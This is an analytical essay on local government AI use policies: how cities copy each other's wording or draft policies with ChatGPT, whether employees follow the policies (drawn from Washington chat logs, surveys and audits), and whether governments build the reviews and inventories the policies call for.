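Some policies share wording with no obvious source. The City of Lake Forest Park's *General Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* opens by tying the use of generative AI to four requirements: data protection, public records, non-discrimination and accurate information. MRSC's summaries of policies from Kirkland and Puyallup, also in Washington, list the same four in the same order and in almost the same words. Lake Forest Park's next sentence, on "acceptable use and responsible stewardship", resembles MRSC's summary of Benton County's policy. The four policies are probably related, but the wording doesn't show which came first or whether they all drew on a fifth text.

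### Leftovers in North Pole and Haymarket

North Pole's policy, which Homer's mayor attached, defines generative AI in nearly the same words as Seattle's, down to the example of "text-to-code systems", but does not credit Seattle. North Pole also kept a sentence stating that the policy includes principles for AI in general but applies only to generative AI. That sentence makes sense in Seattle's policy, which opens with seven principles for all kinds of AI, but North Pole's policy has no such list.

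Seattle uses "HITL" as the abbreviation for "human in the loop", which means that a person reviews the output. The policy of North Pole, Alaska, has "HILT" instead. If "HILT" turns up in another Alaskan city's policy, it probably came from North Pole.

The council papers of Haymarket, a small town in Virginia, included both the town's draft *Artificial Intelligence Policy* and the City of Richmond's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), a finished regulation. The two share very little wording, and Haymarket's draft doesn't repeat Richmond's mistakes, such as listing the same permitted use twice. Haymarket therefore seems to have used Richmond's policy as an example rather than as a template.

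Haymarket's draft inherited a different mistake. In February 2025, the Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* barred state employees from using the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Haymarket copied the opening of that ban, so its rule applies to any "employee or contract employee of any agency of the Commonwealth of Virginia". The town then extended the ban to free AI applications and anything else that its manager or council prohibits. Read literally, the rule would restrict which software state employees may use but wouldn't cover the town's own staff. This might do little harm, because another clause bars town staff from using any AI without permission.

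Haymarket was still editing its text in the spring of 2026. A February draft did not mention personal devices in its scope, but the later draft does. According to draft minutes in the Town of Haymarket's *Town Council* (2026), the council discussed the policy on March 30, and the vice mayor agreed to work with staff on a list of approved AI systems. Haymarket had therefore not yet adopted the policy and could still fix the sentence about DeepSeek.

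### The advice from North Carolina

"Don't just copy and paste" is the first of the 14 recommendations that Coates' Canons published in September 2026. The post's author, from the University of North Carolina School of Government, had seen policies from around the country circulating online for several years. The post warns about shared and sometimes illogical terms but gives no count or examples, so the warning rests on an expert's impression. The leftovers in Dublin and Haymarket are the kind of thing it describes. Everett, Washington, which modelled its policy on the GovAI template, may be another example. RANGE Media reported that Everett's new policy would ban autonomous weapons, which a city government is unlikely to buy.

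The main argument against copying is that governments differ in their state law, technology, staff, money, size and tolerance for risk. For example, Sonoma's policy warns that using AI to transcribe calls may break California's law on recording conversations. Coates' Canons explains that an employee in North Carolina who sends an AI tool to record a meeting they don't attend could violate that state's wiretapping law, unless a human participant agrees to the recording. A North Carolina county that copied Sonoma's clause would warn its staff about another state's law and might not tell them that a participant's agreement matters.

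The post recommends involving lawyers and IT staff and starting with a list of the AI tools employees already use. These steps would have helped with most of the mistakes above. A lawyer would probably have noticed that Haymarket's rule covered the wrong employees, and an IT manager in Dublin might have pointed out that the risk levels were missing.

### Asking a chatbot for a policy

A government can also ask a chatbot to write its AI policy. A Coates' Canons post describes a draft ChatGPT produced when asked for a policy suited to a local government in North Carolina. The draft had 28 sections, and much of it was redundant or unnecessary. It also specified which uses to allow or prohibit and how risky various uses were. The post argues that people who know the local circumstances should make those choices. A small town with no other draft might leave ChatGPT's choices unchanged because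 they look like settled practice.

Bellingham, Washington, drafted its AI policy partly with ChatGPT. Records that the reporter Nate Sanford obtained show that an employee in the city's IT department asked ChatGPT questions about AI policy over more than a year. In one prompt, the employee asked it to "create an example ai policy for a city government". RANGE Media reports that seven of the ten guiding principles in the city's draft appear to be partly copied from ChatGPT's answers. A sentence encouraging the use of AI "to enhance public services" matches ChatGPT's wording almost exactly.

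The city's main change to the principles was to replace "AI system" with "solution". This may have widened their scope, because a "solution" could be any software the city buys. It would also lower a similarity score without changing much else.

Bellingham's IT director, Don Burdick, defended the method, saying that staff had vetted ChatGPT's output, that there was "a lot of back-and-forth", and that this was how the city wanted employees to use such tools. The long record of questions partly supports this. But a city's principles state its values, and most of Bellingham's seem to have started as a chatbot's suggestions. The policy was still a draft when *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* (Sanford, 2025) reported this in August 2025, and the city expected to adopt it by the end of the year.

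Bellingham and Sonoma are probably not the only governments to have done this. The *Working AI Policy* of the Town of Clinton, New York, lists developing policies and procedures among the uses of generative AI. It also allows staff to use AI to draft local laws and research what comparable towns do, so they could use a chatbot both to find a neighbour's policy and to edit it.

### How chatbots could make policies alike

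Chatbots could produce similar policies for cities that never used a common template. Odelberg's handbook compares ChatGPT to autocomplete on a phone. The model learns patterns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, then predicts a likely next word, adds it and repeats. If somebody asks for a city AI policy without details, the model will tend to produce the headings and phrases most common in such documents. Two clerks who type the same short request should therefore get similar drafts. Even chatbots from different companies may give similar answers, since the companies train them on much of the same public text.

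In some cases, policies written with chatbots would still have a common source. San José's and Seattle's policies have been online since 2023, so they may be in the chatbots' training data, and a chatbot that searches the web may retrieve them while it writes. A city could then adopt Seattle's ideas without anyone there knowing. Once cities publish policies that chatbots helped to write, those texts may become training data for later models.

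Similarity that comes from chatbots should look different from ordinary copying. Chatbots usually pick among likely words partly at random, so two drafts will often cover the same topics in the same order but are less likely to share long passages. The drafts should score high on a comparison of meanings and lower on shared runs of ten words. The Dublin and San José policies, by contrast, share whole paragraphs. Chatbot similarity would be harder to tell from copying if cities had edited their drafts heavily, or if one had pasted another government's policy into the chatbot and asked for a rewrite.

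A researcher could measure the effect by giving several chatbots the same request many times and scoring how similar the results are. This would show how alike AI policies can be when nobody has supplied a template, and give a better baseline for judging real ones. For a particular city, the best evidence is the chat logs. Governments often have to keep and disclose them, which allowed Sanford to compare Bellingham's draft with ChatGPT's answers.

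### Which governments copy most

The best evidence on which cities imitate others is still Shipan and Volden's study of antismoking rules, in which cities tended to follow their nearest larger neighbour. They estimated how various conditions changed a city's chance of adopting each of three kinds of rule in a given year. Large cities imitated less and were better at learning from earlier adopters. The effect of imitation also faded fastest of the four mechanisms they studied, so a city that did not soon follow its larger neighbour became less likely to imitate it later.

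The finding about larger neighbours applies only partly here. Olympia borrowed from Seattle, a larger city in the same region. But Dublin's text came from California, and Cortez used policies from Boston and Seattle. In Alaska, Homer's mayor looked to North Pole, a smaller city. A published policy is as easy to copy from 2,000 miles away as from the next town, and the lists that associations keep probably matter more than distance.

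The finding about time is harder to apply, because AI policies show long delays between a text and its copies:

| Later text | Apparent source | Months between them | Credited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoma County | California counties' principles | 6 | No |
| Sonoma County | San José guidelines | 12 | No |
| Dublin | San José guidelines | 21 | No |
| Olympia | Washington State guidelines | At least 24 | Yes |
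| Olympia | Seattle policy | 25 | No |
| North Pole | Seattle policy | 29 | No |

These cases came to light because their wording matches, so they don't show how long governments usually wait. Still, it seems more likely that these governments decided to write a policy for their own reasons and then looked for a convenient text, because a two-year delay does not look like a rush to keep up with an admired city. Shipan and Volden measured when cities adopted a rule, not where its wording came from, so their study can't separate the decision to adopt a rule from the choice of text. Their sample also left out small towns such as Haymarket, and the antismoking rules they studied restrict the public, while an AI use policy mainly restricts a government's own staff.

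In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), the political scientists Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared the text of laws as policies spread from state to state. They found that legislatures with fewer resources, especially staff, copied more of other states' language. This is probably because rewriting a law takes time and expertise, which legislatures with few staff lack.

That reason should apply at least as strongly to local government. Seattle said its 2023 policy took six months of work, which few small towns could manage. Similarly, small police agencies in California were far more likely than large ones to subscribe to Lexipol. Still, a legislature has professional bill drafters and passes its laws in public, while one IT director may write a city's AI policy alone. Large cities also copy, as Sacramento did from the GovAI template. To test the idea properly, a researcher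 would have to score a broad sample of local policies against the best-known texts and compare the results with each government's staffing.

Local governments with few staff can still adapt a copied policy carefully. North Pole relies on an IT consultant, while Seattle has an IT department, so North Pole rewrote the approval rules to fit. It also cited two Alaska Supreme Court decisions on public records and warned staff not to enter a business's confidential sales tax returns into AI tools.

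## Whether employees know and follow the adopted policy

North Pole's warning about sales tax returns protects a business only if the clerk who handles the returns has heard of it. One test of hollow compliance is therefore what employees do. Five signs are observable from outside, though each needs a different kind of evidence:

- Employees know that the policy exists. A survey can show this, if the researcher also knows which employers have one.
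- They can apply it. An interviewer can describe an ordinary task, such as summarising public comments, and ask what the policy allows.
- They use approved tools. Licence and network records show part of this, but not what people do on their own phones.
- They keep their prompts and the chatbot's answers. A public-records request tests this directly.
- They disclose their use of AI where the policy requires it. To check, someone has to compare finished documents with chat logs.

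### Two years of chat logs

The best evidence of what employees do comes from Washington State. Sanford (2025) reported in *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* that two public media organisations, Cascade PBS and KNKX, filed records requests with nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, so most of the findings are about them.

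Much of the staff's ChatGPT use was mundane, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. Staff also asked it to summarise court cases, write criteria for judging contracts and update the cities' long-term development plans. RANGE Media reported that when a Bellingham resident complained that nobody had ploughed her street, a city employee pasted her email into ChatGPT and sent her its reply with four words added. An Everett employee used ChatGPT for an application for $7 million in federal housing money, and for letters of support that other officials and organisations would sign. The final application contained 23 letters, almost all identical to ChatGPT's drafts.

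Neither city had a formal AI policy at the time. Washington's interim guidelines, under which every label should include the exact prompt, applied only to state agencies. Everett's IT department had sent staff its own guidance in mid-2024, asking them to clearly label any AI-assisted writing the city sent to outsiders "for the purpose of public policy decision making".

None of the records that Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI. This broke no city rule in Bellingham, but in Everett it sometimes went against the guidance. In spring 2025, for example, Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent a letter urging a member of Congress to co-sponsor a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. The letter did not disclose that ChatGPT had written all of it from a three-sentence prompt. Sanford found several unlabelled examples from after the guidance was issued, but did not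 count how many documents should have had a label, so a compliance rate can't be calculated.

Franklin told Sanford that people would want to know when a government uses AI. She couldn't remember whether her staff had told her where the letter came from, and said she was "quite comfortable" with them using AI. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, thought labels would prove unnecessary because AI is becoming so common. The city's IT director, Don Burdick, argued that employees who review a chatbot's text take responsibility for it, so they don't need to disclose that they used one.

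Both mayors said staff check AI output for mistakes, and the logs mostly support this. ChatGPT invented passenger figures for Bellingham's airport and cited a nonexistent state law to an Everett police officer. It also reported that public comments on Everett's development plan showed concern about rapid growth, but the employee reading them saw general support for more housing. Staff caught many such errors, and RANGE Media reports that they corrected most of those in the drafts. They seem to have checked output much more reliably than they labelled it. One likely reason is that a false figure can embarrass whoever submits it, while few people would notice a missing label without seeing the logs.

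A Bellingham IT employee gave ChatGPT the city's computer code for tracking homeless encampments, and a detective's chats contained information about an open case. Records officers had to redact both. Burdick said the city's training makes clear that staff should not enter confidential information. The logs don't show whether these employees ignored the training, forgot it or used ChatGPT before they received it.

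### Chats that nobody saved

The requests produced no chats from elected officials in either city. Lund had used ChatGPT and Claude for work without logging in, so she had no saved chats to hand over. She described the work as "transitory", meaning the city did not have to keep it, and said she now makes sure to log in.

Guidance from the Washington Public Ports Association partly supports Lund. Many chatbot logs count as transitory records under the state's retention schedules, but this can depend on the topic and on what the chat produced. A request to make an email more polite would probably count as transitory. Lund also used chatbots for proclamations and for help with public speaking. Those chats are harder to classify, and nobody can check the ones that no longer exist.

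MRSC quotes a city policy that requires employees to keep their prompts and outputs or be able to retrieve them on request. Using a chatbot without logging in would normally break that rule, even for a trivial question. The rule is easier to follow if employers provide accounts that save chat history automatically.

Saved chats can also reveal misconduct that has little to do with AI. According to KPUG's *New details emerge following City of Bellingham’s use of AI*, a city employee allegedly used ChatGPT to write bidding requirements that would "favor" one software company, whose bid was $1 million higher than the runner-up's. The allegation came to light because the city still had the chat. Lund called the allegations serious and opened an investigation, but said there seemed to be more context than the public records showed. Ordinary rules on fair purchasing would cover such conduct even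 without an AI policy.

### What employees tell surveys

Surveys cover far more workplaces than the Washington records do, but they depend on what employees know and are willing to admit. Giesecke's *AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2024) presented an early national survey, which the Hoover Institution summarises. Young's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (2025) reported a larger one for the MissionSquare Research Institute. Google sponsored the most recent, Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which covers ten countries.

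| Survey | US respondents | Use AI at work | Knowledge of a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giesecke, 2024 | Over 1,000 in 12 states | 25% | 51% did not know if one existed; 9% said none did |
| Young, January 2025 | 2,000 state and local employees | 46% | 35% reported limits on AI tools; 50% said there were none; 15% were not sure |
| Public First, late 2025 | About 300 | At least 55% | More than a third were unclear, according to Coates' Canons |

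Coates' Canons puts the share of American public sector workers who use AI at work at 72 percent, rather than 55. The higher number almost certainly comes from Public First, which found that 76 percent of US public servants use AI in their personal lives and that 72 percent of that group also use it at work. Multiplied together, those figures mean that about 55 percent of everyone surveyed use AI both personally and at work. People who use AI only at work would raise the total, but the published figures don't show how many there are.

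The sample is also small and not random. Public First's *Methodology* describes about 300 respondents per country, recruited from online panels whose members are paid a little to take surveys. Even a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points.

The share of employees who are unsure about a policy appears to fall from 51 percent to a little over a third, but the surveys differ too much in their samples and questions to establish a trend. Young, for instance, asked about policies that "prohibit or limit" AI tools, so an employee whose policy only requires fact-checking could answer no.

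A larger problem is that the published results do not link employees' answers to their employers' actual rules. An employee who is unsure whether a policy exists may work for a city that has none, as most local governments did in ICMA's 2024 survey. That uncertainty is a sign of hollow compliance only if the government has adopted a policy. Employees can also follow a rule when their employer has no written AI policy, as in the Ohio health districts that barred sensitive data from AI tools.

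The one useful finding on conduct in Young's survey is that 42 percent of respondents said staff review AI-generated content always or most of the time, while 28 percent said they do so rarely or never. Twenty-eight percent is high given that human review is among the most common requirements in AI policies, but it is unclear from this figure how many of those respondents worked under such a requirement.

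Uncertainty about a policy can stop employees from doing things it allows. InnovateUS, a nonprofit that trains public employees, collected 106,300 survey responses from people about to take its courses. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that 19 percent of those who did not use AI were unsure whether they were allowed to. Course-takers are volunteers, so they don't represent all government workers. They reported more confidence after training, but it is unknown whether they changed how they work. *From Curiosity to Capability*, a Reboot Democracy article on the same data, identifies the effect on everyday work as the next thing to measure.

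The article also describes a case from Victoria, Australia, that shows why knowing about a policy is not enough. A child protection worker with no AI training used ChatGPT to help write a report to a children's court. The worker entered confidential details about the family and did not notice that ChatGPT's text understated signs of danger. A rule requiring staff to "review all output" would have been little help to someone who didn't know what mistakes to look for.

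### Clear rules and unapproved tools

A Scottish survey gives some reason to doubt that unclear rules are the main reason employees use unapproved tools. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that 21 percent of the 130 public sector staff surveyed admitted using personal, unapproved AI tools for work at least occasionally. Among those who called their organisation's rules clear and well communicated, the share was almost one in five. With so few respondents, the difference between the two figures might be only a handful of people.

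Some of the Scottish respondents knowingly broke the rules because the approved tool was worse. A local authority manager said that staff mostly followed the policy, but that some, including the manager, used ChatGPT or Claude for general research and wording because those tools worked better. This breach is mild if no confidential data is involved, but because it is deliberate, more training on the policy would be unlikely to change it.

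Public First reports much larger differences. In workplaces with high "empowerment", its term for clear permission and support from leaders, 91 percent of public servants felt confident using AI, compared with 45 percent where empowerment was low. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026), the press release for the index, attributes this difference to clear rules and support. But Public First measured empowerment by asking employees how clear and supportive they found their leaders and rules. People who are comfortable with AI may rate both their own confidence and their workplace more favourably. Confidence also doesn't show that employees follow the policy, since a confident employee can still paste a personnel file into a chatbot.

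In the index, 64 percent of enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with poor access to approved tools used personal logins for work, and 70 percent had used AI without their manager knowing. Public First does not give the same figures for workplaces with good access, so the effect of providing better tools is hard to judge.

Some governments have still decided to provide a tool rather than rely on a ban. Seattle's mayor said the city was letting employees use Microsoft Copilot because ignoring AI tools would neither stop people using them nor help the city comply with its duties on privacy, transparency and records (City of Seattle, 2026). Everett planned to require Copilot unless an employee obtained an exemption, while Bellingham encouraged it but let staff keep using ChatGPT. Everett's rule is easier to check, because any ChatGPT use without an exemption would be a breach.

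### What small Pennsylvania governments asked for

Silva, Schwanke and Ruff's survey is one of the few to look at small governments, which have the least staff to explain or enforce a policy. Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute, worked on the project with the Local Government Academy, a nonprofit that trains local officials. Most of the 35 respondents were senior staff in places of 5,000 to 20,000 people. More than half said their workplace had introduced an enterprise tool such as Copilot, but more than a quarter were using free personal accounts for work.

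The survey's respondents received little direction from their leaders. About two-fifths described their leadership's position on AI as neutral or unclear, and only two said that leaders actively discouraged it. Most workplaces had no policy on generative AI, so the survey provides more evidence about how staff use it without rules than about whether they follow rules. More than half of the respondents without a policy thought one would be valuable.

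Silva and colleagues warn that the sample is small, self-selected and not nationally representative. Pennsylvania has 2,555 municipalities, and officials interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. Senior staff may also know more than clerks or road crews about their employer's rules, but less about how those workers use AI.

Half of the respondents named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to using AI responsibly, while 38 percent named budgets. They most wanted examples from nearby governments and basic training for everyday office work. Silva and colleagues conclude that local governments "do not want another framework", although they do want help writing a policy. A template can provide some of that help, but it cannot show a borough secretary how a neighboring borough handles meeting notes.

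### No comparison of before and after

No published study seems to track what employees did before and after their government adopted an AI policy, or to compare governments that copied their policies with governments that wrote their own. Without such studies, nobody can say how much a policy changes behaviour or whether staff are more likely to ignore a copied one. It is reasonable to suspect that they are, since people who never discussed a rule may not understand it, but a small town could also write its own policy and then neglect it.

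A simple comparison of governments with and without policies would not show whether the policies change employees' behaviour. Governments that adopt early may have more staff, more interest in AI or a recent scandal, and any of these could affect behaviour. AI use has also risen so quickly that breaches could increase after adoption even if each employee became more careful.

Washington is a good place for a better study because the logs from 2023 to 2025 can serve as a baseline. In August 2025, Everett and Bellingham both expected to adopt policies by the end of the year. Everett's was based on the GovAI template, and Bellingham's was based partly on ChatGPT's answers. A researcher could request later logs from each city, draw a random sample of letters and reports, and count how many should have had a label and how many did.

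Such a study would have trouble isolating the policy's effect. Everett planned to move its staff to Copilot at about the same time, so a change might come from the new tool. Employees in both cities also know by now that reporters may read their chats. Several logs from the original request end with someone asking ChatGPT how to export their history, and Lund changed her own habits. Adding a city that received less attention would help.

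### When the rule is at fault

Employees sometimes break a rule because nobody could follow it sensibly, and the main example is the requirement to disclose AI use. Many policies leave it unclear whether this requirement covers internal messages or heavily revised drafts, and Coates' Canons adds that governments generally don't ask staff to label work they did with other everyday technology. Under an unclear policy, two careful employees can reach opposite answers, and an inspector can't fairly call either non-compliant.

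Washington's guidelines, by contrast, are too demanding. Bellingham's draft AI policy came partly from more than a year of prompts, so a label quoting them all might run to many pages. Copying can spread this labeling rule to governments that never considered how it would work, though Olympia cut it from its version of the state's text.

Everett's guidance was more practical but still left many cases unclear. It covered material produced "in whole or in part by AI". Simone Tarver, the city's communications manager, distinguished between text that a chatbot generates from scratch and text that it helps to improve, and said the city was still discussing where to draw the line. An employee asked ChatGPT to write a speech for Mayor Franklin to give at a Sound Transit meeting, but the speech Franklin gave only vaguely resembled ChatGPT's version. Reasonable people could disagree about whether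 it needed a disclosure.

The guidance clearly called for a label on the letter about drones, because ChatGPT wrote all of it and it went to a recipient outside the city to influence legislation. Vague wording therefore can't explain why it had no label. The employee may not have known about the guidance, may have forgotten it, or may have preferred not to mention AI. Reluctance to disclose AI use is common elsewhere. Coates' Canons cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, not limited to government, in which 57 percent of employees said they had used AI at work in "non-transparent" ways, such as presenting its output as their own.

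A label disclosing AI use may also make some residents think less of a city's letter. In a 2026 NBC News poll that Coates' Canons cites, 57 percent of registered voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But this is also a reason for disclosure, since it suggests that people care whether a city used AI. The Bellingham resident who complained about the snow felt "totally dismissed" when she learned that the city had used ChatGPT to write its reply, and she wondered whether anybody had seriously considered her complaint. She had no way of knowing that an employee had at least told ChatGPT to mention that crews had been out ploughing.

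Burdick's argument that review makes disclosure unnecessary is strongest for routine text. Residents mainly need a parking notice to be correct, and an employee can check that. The argument is weaker for a letter of support or a reply to a complaint, because the reader may take the wording as a sign of how much thought the sender gave the matter.

Everett's planned policy would recommend citing AI when staff use it for "more than mere language refinement". This makes it clearer that correcting grammar needs no label. But a recommendation is hard to violate, so Everett's recorded compliance could improve even if its staff didn't change what they do. Anyone comparing compliance before and after the policy would have to apply the same standard to both periods.

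Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence* has a narrower rule that is easier to follow. When staff use AI to generate computer code, the documentation must name the employee responsible for it, and the policy provides a sample sentence with the tool, its version and the reviewer. A city could require the same when a chatbot writes the first draft of anything on a short list of documents, such as letters that an elected official signs, replies to complaints and reports to the council. Some cases would still be debatable, but employees and inspectors would know which documents to check.

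## Whether governments build the reviews, inventories and staff the policy calls for

Deciding which letters need an AI label helps only if somebody has the job of checking them. The other test of hollow compliance is therefore what a government builds after it adopts a policy. Each sign of capacity leaves records that an outsider can ask for, and each can mislead:

| Sign | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
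|---|---|---|
| Named officer | Hours for the work, power to refuse | The title goes to someone with no time |
| Completed reviews | Dated forms with reasons | Every system gets the same answer |
| Public inventory | The list and its dates | Departments leave out disputed systems |
| Changed contracts | Signed contracts with AI terms | Only the blank form changes |
| Incident reports | Reports and what followed | An empty file may mean nobody reports |
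| Refused or retired systems | Decisions and reasons | Nobody in the city wanted the system |
| Revised policy | Old and new texts | Only titles and dates change |

### How the look of capacity can replace it

In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for cases where governments in poor countries adopt the laws and agencies of well-run states without getting any better at their work. They explain this partly by how outsiders judge governments. A donor can easily see whether a country has an anti-corruption agency, but finding out whether the agency catches anyone takes years, so the government gets money and approval for having one. That approval removes the pressure to make the agency work, and officials who want to try something less impressive but more useful get little support.

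They also write that a new agency given a full set of duties before it can handle them will fail, and its staff will learn to keep the paperwork going instead of doing the work. Their remedy is to start with a problem that local officials want to solve, try small changes and keep what works.

Both dangers could arise in a town that adopts the GovAI template. The council might see the policy, assume somebody is dealing with AI, and not fund the reviews. The clerk who becomes the AI officer might get seven pages of duties at once. But the comparison is limited, because most American cities already have working purchasing offices, lawyers and auditors, and few receive money for having an AI policy.

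Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell make a different pessimistic argument in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). They argue that as outsiders demand more audits and evaluations, organisations find it harder to ignore their own rules. Organisations then carry out the rules, but the work may have little to do with the purpose. Bromley and Powell call this a gap between means and ends, and expect it where results are hard to measure. Unlike ignoring a policy, carrying it out this way also takes staff time. A city could complete a risk form for every AI tool it buys and never change a purchase because of one. Most tests for hollow compliance would miss this, so a researcher also has to check whether any review altered a decision.

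### What a written promise lets other people do

People can use a policy's promises even if officials made them for show. An employee can cite them in an argument with a department head, an auditor can check whether the city kept them, and a resident can complain if it didn't.

The best evidence on whether governments follow through on policies they adopt comes from human rights treaties. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression between 1976 and 1999 and found that governments often ratified treaties for appearance's sake, and that ratifying did not by itself improve their conduct. Conduct improved with stronger ties to international citizens' groups, which could press governments to meet the standards they had accepted. By analogy, an AI policy should have the most effect where a union, newspaper or auditor is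 ready to hold the government to it.

Local surveillance rules can work in a similar way. In October 2025, the San Francisco Office of the Controller (2025) sent the city's supervisors an audit of the local ordinance on acquiring surveillance technology. Without the ordinance, the auditors would have had to argue about what the city should do before checking whether the city had done it.

For the City of Fort Worth's *Artificial Intelligence Audit* (2026), auditors tested the Texas city's AI policy by surveying 27 departments, interviewing staff and watching employees use AI. Eighteen departments used AI, five did not, and four did not reply. The auditors found no breaches of the policy, which dates from December 2023. But they found that staff could still access the old text in February 2026, two months after the city replaced it. The city's AI governance board and review committee also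 first met in February, about 26 months after the first policy took effect.

The audit's finding of no breaches has limits. Fort Worth's policy requires AI platforms to go through the same review as other software, but the audit does not report whether any of the 26 tools that departments named had passed that review. The tools included Replika, a companion chatbot, and Suno, which generates music. The analysis of free and purchased AI software was left to a later audit. Employees who know that an auditor is watching may also be more careful than the Washington employees whose chat logs reporters obtained.

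An auditor can work without a policy to test, but results may come more slowly. In 2023, New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up in August 2026 found the city had only "partially implemented" all three of his recommendations. The city had set up a steering committee and begun assessing risks. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that it still had no complete inventory, that risk assessments were voluntary or consultative, and that it relied on agencies to report their own tools.

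City council laws also required New York to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. City Hall told reporters that the budget included six positions for the office, but by September it had announced nothing more about the office's work. A legal deadline evidently doesn't guarantee that a city will create an office, but it does let the public see when the office is late. Austin's council went further with an AI resolution that, according to Smart Cities Dive, requires a public audit of the city's AI use every year.

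### San José's reviews came before its policy

San José has the fullest record of any government that uses the GovAI template's text, but most of what it built is older than the text. Before the city had a formal AI policy, it compared its practices with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Its self-assessment lists technology reviews and a public register of algorithms as existing practices, and the lack of a citywide policy as a gap. In its June 2024 policy, the city therefore wrote down a system it already had and added some missing parts.

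San José graded itself on the framework's 72 items, where 1 meant no action yet and 3 meant fully established. It averaged 2.8 for identifying risks in context, 2.3 each for governing and managing them, and 1.7 for measuring them. The measurement score is low partly because some items concern building AI models, which the city rarely does. But the city also admitted that it needed procedures for stress testing, recording errors, noticing when a system's performance drifts, and retiring systems. Its AI policy now has a clause on retiring systems, though a case of the city retiring one under that clause would be better evidence that the procedure works in practice.

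San José has refused some systems. The City of San José's *Privacy in Practice* describes four proposals that its privacy officer rejected:

- Light poles with cameras, because the vendor handled video insecurely.
- Bands to track schoolchildren's health and location, although the vendor offered to pay the city $10,000.
- Cameras to identify and follow homeless people.
- A licence-plate database that would have let other police agencies search the city's data without its approval.

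These refusals show that the review can block proposals. But all four were vendor offers, which are easier to turn down than a system a city department badly wants. The licence-plate case is the most convincing, because San José's police use plate readers and the privacy officer blocked one way of sharing the data. The officer made these decisions under the city's Digital Privacy Policy, so they aren't evidence that the AI policy changed anything.

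The City of San José's handbook requires the city to publish each system's impact assessment and the vendor's answers alongside its public inventory. Departments must also report yearly figures on how well certain systems work. Readers could check those reports for a gap between what the city does and what it achieves. The city has already published some results. Axios' *What SF can learn from San Jose's AI deployment* reports that cameras on city vehicles identified potholes with 97 percent accuracy and rubbish with 88 percent. These figures do not measure whether the city now fills potholes sooner.

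The handbook describes its risk analysis as designed for the city's "limited capacity". At a June 2024 meeting of the GovAI Coalition (2024), San José's team consisted of the chief information officer, a privacy officer, a privacy and AI analyst, and a fellow. They were also helping to run a national network, so it is hard to estimate how many hours they had left to review the city's own systems. The team was small for a city of about 970,000 people, but most adopters could spare far fewer staff.

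Checking only that an advisory body exists can overstate a government's capacity to oversee AI, because the government may ignore its advice. San José's self-assessment counts its Digital Privacy Advisory Taskforce among the people who govern AI. But Vice's *The ‘Capital of Silicon Valley’ Is Ignoring Its Privacy Experts* reported, based on emails from a records request, that the city had been ignoring the taskforce's experts and clashing with them.

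### Seventeen systems in San Diego County

San Diego County joined the GovAI Coalition before its supervisors adopted an AI policy on September 30, 2025, according to the county's *The County and Artificial Intelligence*. The county's summary of the policy and the template's list of duties both begin with duties to uphold the principles and conduct risk reviews. The county probably borrowed some of its policy from the template, but confirming this would require comparing the full texts.

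San Diego County's policy has produced a public list, *Artificial intelligence*, that gives the purpose, impact rating and starting date of 17 systems. Fourteen of the dates fall after the policy's adoption, and one system is due to start on December 18, 2026, so someone is clearly keeping the list up to date. New York City's auditors could not say that the city was maintaining a complete inventory.

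The county's list rates every system "No significant impact". This is plausible for software that adds captions to videos, but harder to accept for systems that summarise clinicians' notes, help ambulance crews fill in patient records, or summarise residents' comments to the supervisors. A clinician who relies on a summary that leaves out a symptom could harm a patient. ChatGPT misread residents' comments in Everett, so a summary could also give supervisors a wrong idea of what the public wants. The county may have good reasons for its ratings, such as a rule that staff must check every summary, but the list does not give them.

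The list also includes no systems from the sheriff, who may use no AI, may fall outside the policy, or may not have reported anything. Only three systems have start dates before the policy, surprisingly few for a county of 3.3 million people, so older ones may be missing.

The county's main technology contract would be a better test of the policy's force than a list of 17 tools, because AI terms in the signed version would bind a company that handles much of the county's technology. Government Technology's *San Diego County Seeks New Policy to Govern Use of AI* reports that supervisors wanted the staff's analysis in time to consider new requirements for the $1 billion contract, which was soon up for renewal.

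The only evidence for the cities of Sacramento and Santa Cruz is the policies themselves, so it is too early to judge whether either city is following its policy. Sacramento's took effect only in January 2026. A records request there could ask for completed AI Reviews, vendors' technical documentation and notices to unions. If Santa Cruz is following its policy, it should have a list of approved tools, yearly checks by departments and records of the IT manager's inspections.

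### Sonoma's list of tools and Seattle's second policy

Sonoma County borrowed much of its policy's wording, but it has built one of the most useful procedures among these governments. The county's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies Use Authorizations & Restrictions* (2026) sets out what employees may do with each approved tool and which data they may enter.

The limits differ in ways that suggest someone examined the products. Employees may use Adobe's image generator with public data only, but may use Adobe's PDF assistant with confidential data other than health and criminal justice information. They may enter only public information into free ChatGPT, and must first opt out of letting OpenAI train on it. The ChatGPT entry directs them to Microsoft's Copilot, which the county has approved for confidential work.

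In an earlier version of Sonoma County's *Authorized Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies List*, the technology department reviewed the tools and set general conditions for all of them. The 2026 version adds the county's lawyers as reviewers and gives each tool its own conditions. Employees can follow these conditions without understanding the policy's principles, but the list doesn't prove that they follow them. The list also leaves final approval to department heads, whose decisions would be in separate records.

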